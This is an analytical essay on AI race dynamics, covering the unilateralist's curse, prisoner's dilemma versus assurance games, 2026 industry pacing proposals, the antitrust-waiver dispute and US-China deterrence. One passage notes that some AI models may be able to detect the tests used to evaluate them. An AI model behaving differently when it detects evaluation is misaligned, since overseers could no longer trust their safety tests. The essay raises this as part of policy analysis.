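Even people who care only about the common good can cause harm if each is free to act alone. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) consider a group whose members each judge whether an action would be good for everyone. If any member can take the action alone, the most optimistic member in effect decides for the group.

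Suppose five laboratories could each publish a dangerous model that anyone could then copy, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all five judge correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one publishes the model. With ten laboratories, that chance would be 65%.

Physicists faced a similar problem in 1939, when Leo Szilard asked colleagues in several countries not to publish research that could lead to an atomic bomb. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris defeated this attempt at secrecy on its own by reporting that splitting uranium released enough neutrons to make a chain reaction plausible. Within days, German physicists had written to their government about the possibility.

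Bostrom and his colleagues suggest that people in this position should be less willing to act on their own judgement than they would be if nobody else could act. To bring the group's chance of a mistake back to 10%, each of the five laboratories would have to reduce its own to about 2%. If they voted instead, and publication needed three votes out of five, the chance of publishing the harmful model would be below 1%, as long as their errors remained independent.

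The curse does not apply if the group already decides by vote, or if each member has properly taken the others' judgements into account. It is also weaker when everyone makes the same mistake. If all five laboratories relied on one misleading test, the chance of publication could stay at 10%, but a vote would not reduce it. This matters for AI because developers use similar tests and some models may be able to detect them.

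The curse also doesn't explain why a developer races when it already thinks racing is harmful. Such a developer races because it fears what will happen if it stops and its rivals don't, not because it has misjudged the action. The curse is more relevant to whoever starts a race or releases something that nobody can recall.

If any one member can block an action, the group has the opposite problem and blocks good actions too often. Suppose five evaluators could each stop a model, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a safe one. Together they would block 41% of safe models. A rule for pacing AI therefore shouldn't simply give everyone a veto.

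### Two kinds of game

Two sides may race even when both would be better off if both stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma, they race because each side prefers to race whatever the other does. In an assurance game, each side would stop if it knew the other would, and it races only because it can't be sure. The table gives one side's payoffs in each game, with invented numbers.

| Game and choice | Other side stops | Other side races |
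|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: stop | 3 | 0 |
| Prisoner's dilemma: race | 4 | 1 |
| Assurance game: stop | 4 | 0 |
| Assurance game: race | 3 | 1 |

The prisoner's dilemma and the assurance game look the same from outside while both sides are racing. The way to tell them apart is to ask whether each side would stop if it were certain that the other had. It would in the assurance game, but not in the prisoner's dilemma.

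In a prisoner's dilemma, limits need to be enforced, because each side gains by breaking a promise to stop even if the other keeps its word. A penalty of more than 1 point for racing would make stopping the better choice whatever the other side does. If the sides meet repeatedly and can see what the other does, the threat of a renewed race can serve as the penalty, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model of pacing.

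In an assurance game, each side mainly needs confidence that the other will stop. With these payoffs, a side should stop if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the other will. If being left behind were worth −4 instead of 0, it would need to be more than 83% sure. Verification can provide that confidence, and it can also reduce the harm of being left behind by revealing a cheat sooner. Each side could then promise to stop once inspectors confirm that the other is ready to do the same.

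Moral hazard can turn an assurance game into a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose a developer's rival has stopped. Racing on alone would earn the developer $10 billion, but a disaster would cost it $100 billion. It would stop if it thought the chance of disaster from racing was above 10%. If it expected the state to cover half of that loss, it would stop only if it thought the chance was above 20%. At a risk of 15%, expecting a rescue would lead it to race instead of stopping.

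Developers can also be in different games because they disagree about the danger. Without a rescue, a developer that put the risk at 15% would stop if its rival did, while one that put it at 5% would continue even if its rival stopped. Verification would then only confirm to the first developer that its rival was continuing, so the two would need an enforced limit.

### What AI companies have said they would do

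In 2026, several industry leaders described something close to an assurance game. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too. Amodei said at the same meeting that he would prefer slower progress, but that geopolitical rivals were building the same technology and an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He was confident that he and Hassabis could work something out if they had only each other to worry about.

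In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". It said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to control the pace of frontier AI and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them, according to Fortune (2026). The signatories wanted to prepare for a future slowdown and did not ask for an immediate one, as thezvi notes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. They argued that no company or country could slow AI down alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. An assurance game calls for tools that let each party check what the others are doing.

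Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies' position as a different game, but its main point, that any company would be at a disadvantage if it slowed down alone, applies to both games.

In September, Amodei proposed a three-step plan that would help with either. First, each company would let outside evaluators work inside it with access similar to an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify it. He thinks even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well.

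The evaluators would provide verification. Amodei also wants regulation. In a passage quoted by The American Conservative, he called it the most effective way to pace AI because it would bind companies that refuse to cooperate voluntarily. Altman, Musk and Hassabis expressed support for his plan, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

A company's statement that it would stop if its rivals did is weak evidence that it would, because a company that secretly planned to race on would have every reason to say the same. thezvi relays a request from the blogger Scott Alexander that Amodei say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it included everyone who mattered. In November, Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He cited the danger of authoritarian states getting there first, but also the benefits of AI and his belief that it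 can be built safely. He seems willing to slow down if others did, but he may not want to stop even then.

Companies' sacrifices are better evidence than their statements. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. It also introduced an experimental 14-day wait before using a newly trained model for research on the next one's capabilities. In Gan's model, falling six weeks behind two evenly matched rivals would reduce a developer's chance of winning the prize from 33% to about 31%, and falling a year behind would reduce it to 17%. Anthropic's delay therefore suggests that it will accept a small competitive disadvantage for the sake of caution, but does not show what it would do if a year's delay were needed, or if its rivals had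 already stopped.

### The dispute over an antitrust waiver

An agreement between rivals to slow down could be illegal. Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated, verified pause before Amodei's September essay, and Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warned that antitrust law might prevent one. American law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict output, and a court could treat a pacing agreement as that kind of restriction. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* says that existing legal protections for joint research would only partly cover such an agreement.

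Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for some conversations about safety. Three days after the essay appeared, Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that seek an antitrust exemption while also lobbying for regulation. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic. He worried that the companies wanted regulation to keep newcomers out and an exemption that would let them coordinate while protected from new competitors.

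Others doubted that anyone needed a waiver. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company had been working on safety with Anthropic and Google for several weeks without one, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Jonathan Kanter, who used to run the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that antitrust law does not prohibit legitimate safety work.

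Both sides have a point, because they are talking about different kinds of cooperation. In 2014, the FTC and the Justice Department said that competitors could usually share technical information about cyber threats, and the same reasoning could cover warnings about dangerous behaviour in AI models. But an agreement to slow down would require companies to agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases, and Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* notes that the 2014 statement does not settle whether they may do that.

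Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable. A slower race would help today's leaders keep their position, and Il Foglio describes Amodei's plan as a familiar way for a company to raise its rivals' costs, by getting the state to impose on them a restriction the company has already accepted. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules behind an antitrust waiver. Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption, which went further than the narrow waiver in Amodei's essay.

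An ordinary cartel usually raises prices by selling less, but a pacing agreement would not have to work that way. Under Gan's common rule, developers would move computing power from research to serving customers, so they could sell more of their existing models while developing new ones more slowly. A waiver could therefore allow limits on research but forbid any agreement on prices or sales. Customers would still have to wait longer for better models, and regulators would have to make sure that talks about research didn't extend to prices or sales.

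A law limiting the pace of every frontier developer would be simpler, because the companies could obey it without making an agreement among themselves. It could still favour the leading companies if they had too much influence over its wording. But legislators would set the terms in public, and smaller companies could object before the law took effect.

The question was still open in November. The Justice Department was reportedly considering new guidance, and its antitrust chief had offered to meet any frontier developer with a specific concern. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking its contributors whether an agreement to slow down should count as ordinary safety cooperation or needed special protection.

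### An accord on safety that leaves speed free

FedScoop reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown. Instead, on 29 September, he and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to set up internal controls on its models, a team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee to oversee the results.

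The accord is voluntary and sets no penalties. Gan points out that it also leaves each company free to choose how fast it develops AI, so in his model it does nothing to remove the incentive to race. Turning the same four commitments into law would make them binding, but each company would still choose its own speed, so the incentive would remain.

The auditors could still help in an assurance game if they also measured how fast each company was going and told its rivals. The accord doesn't require companies to publish their audit results, so a company can't rely on the audits to learn whether a rival has slowed down.

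Rivals would also need to trust the evaluators. thezvi says companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be one of its evaluators. An evaluator with such a valuable contract might hesitate to report findings that would embarrass its client.

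Amodei's November essay goes further than the accord by proposing legal limits on speed. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help build its successors, except for safety work. Regulators could also block the training or use of models above certain capability levels unless their safeguards had improved to match. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that the essay does not specify those levels.

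If developers went through four more generations of models before reaching the most dangerous level, four 90-day waits would add about a year. In Gan's model, the best rule that delays reaching that level by no more than a year would cut the chance of disaster from 75% to 47%. The real effect could be smaller, because companies could use the wait to prepare for the next round of research.

The proposed rules would bind every frontier company, which is necessary to escape a prisoner's dilemma. They would exempt smaller companies, which partly answers Ferguson's concern about newcomers, but a company catching up with the leaders would eventually have to follow them. Amodei also says a company that obeys the rules should still have to pay for harm it causes through carelessness. Otherwise, it would have less reason to do more than the rules require.

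### When the rivals are states

An American law would not bind Chinese developers, so the same questions arise between governments. *The Manhattan Trap*, by Katzke and Futerman (2025), argues that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, would be self-defeating. People who want to race usually assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, a rival about to lose has a strong reason to attack first. The makers of such a powerful technology might also lose control of it, or they could keep control and use it to escape democratic limits on their power.

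Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries face a "trust dilemma", another name for an assurance game. Each should prefer that nobody builds superintelligence, so an agreement is possible if each can verify what the other is doing.

This conclusion depends on what leaders believe. A president who thought his country could control superintelligence, and would use it well, might keep racing even if China stopped. Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins", which sounds more like a prisoner's dilemma. He might see the game differently if he came to think the winner could lose control, so evidence about that danger could help bring about an agreement as much as better inspections would.

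In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) would rely more on threats. They argue that a state close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, at first with cyberattacks and perhaps eventually with strikes on data centres. They call this "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the great powers' position. To make it more stable, they suggest that states build data centres far from cities and make clear how they would escalate.

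Sabotage can enforce a limit where no world government can. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a side that raced after the other had stopped got 4, while each got 3 if both stopped. If successful sabotage would leave the racing side with nothing, racing would not be worthwhile once the chance of success was above one in four.

The main weakness of this approach is that states would have to judge correctly when a rival had gone too far. Satellites can detect a large data centre but not a better algorithm running inside it. If there were a 5% chance each year that one side attacked because it wrongly believed the other was about to win, the chance of at least one mistaken attack within ten years would be about 40%. The risk grows as more states become capable of sabotage, since only one of them has to misread the evidence (the unilateralist's curse). An attack on a nuclear-armed state's data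 centres could also start a much larger war.

The two papers agree that a rush for dominance would be dangerous, partly because of how rivals would react. Both proposals also depend on states knowing roughly how far their rivals have got. Without that knowledge, Katzke and Futerman's agreement would be hard to trust, and the threat of sabotage might either fail to deter or lead to attacks on harmless projects. Inspections would therefore be worth having whichever paper is right about the game. The choice between an agreement and sabotage matters more once an inspection finds a violation. An agreement might give the violator time to explain or stop, while a policy of sabotage would put pressure on its rivals to act quickly.

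The American and Chinese governments have so far taken only small steps towards such an arrangement. Their officials first met to discuss AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. After Trump and Xi met in September 2026, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a regular dialogue on advanced AI, with the next exchange due by November, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

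An incident channel could prevent some mistaken attacks by helping each government tell a rival's accident from an act of war. It would do little to slow a race, because it does not limit either country's developers or let the other country check how fast they are working.

Amodei welcomed the new channel, but he also wants the United States to keep restricting exports of advanced chips to China. The restrictions make a slowdown safer for the United States, because China would find it harder to overtake waiting American companies with fewer chips. They also make the offer less attractive to China, which would be agreeing to slow down while behind. Alberto reports that Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called Amodei's September proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. China might more easily accept a limit on both countries' most dangerous research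 if it came with some relief from the chip restrictions, but the United States would then rely more heavily on inspections to detect a Chinese project that broke the agreement.
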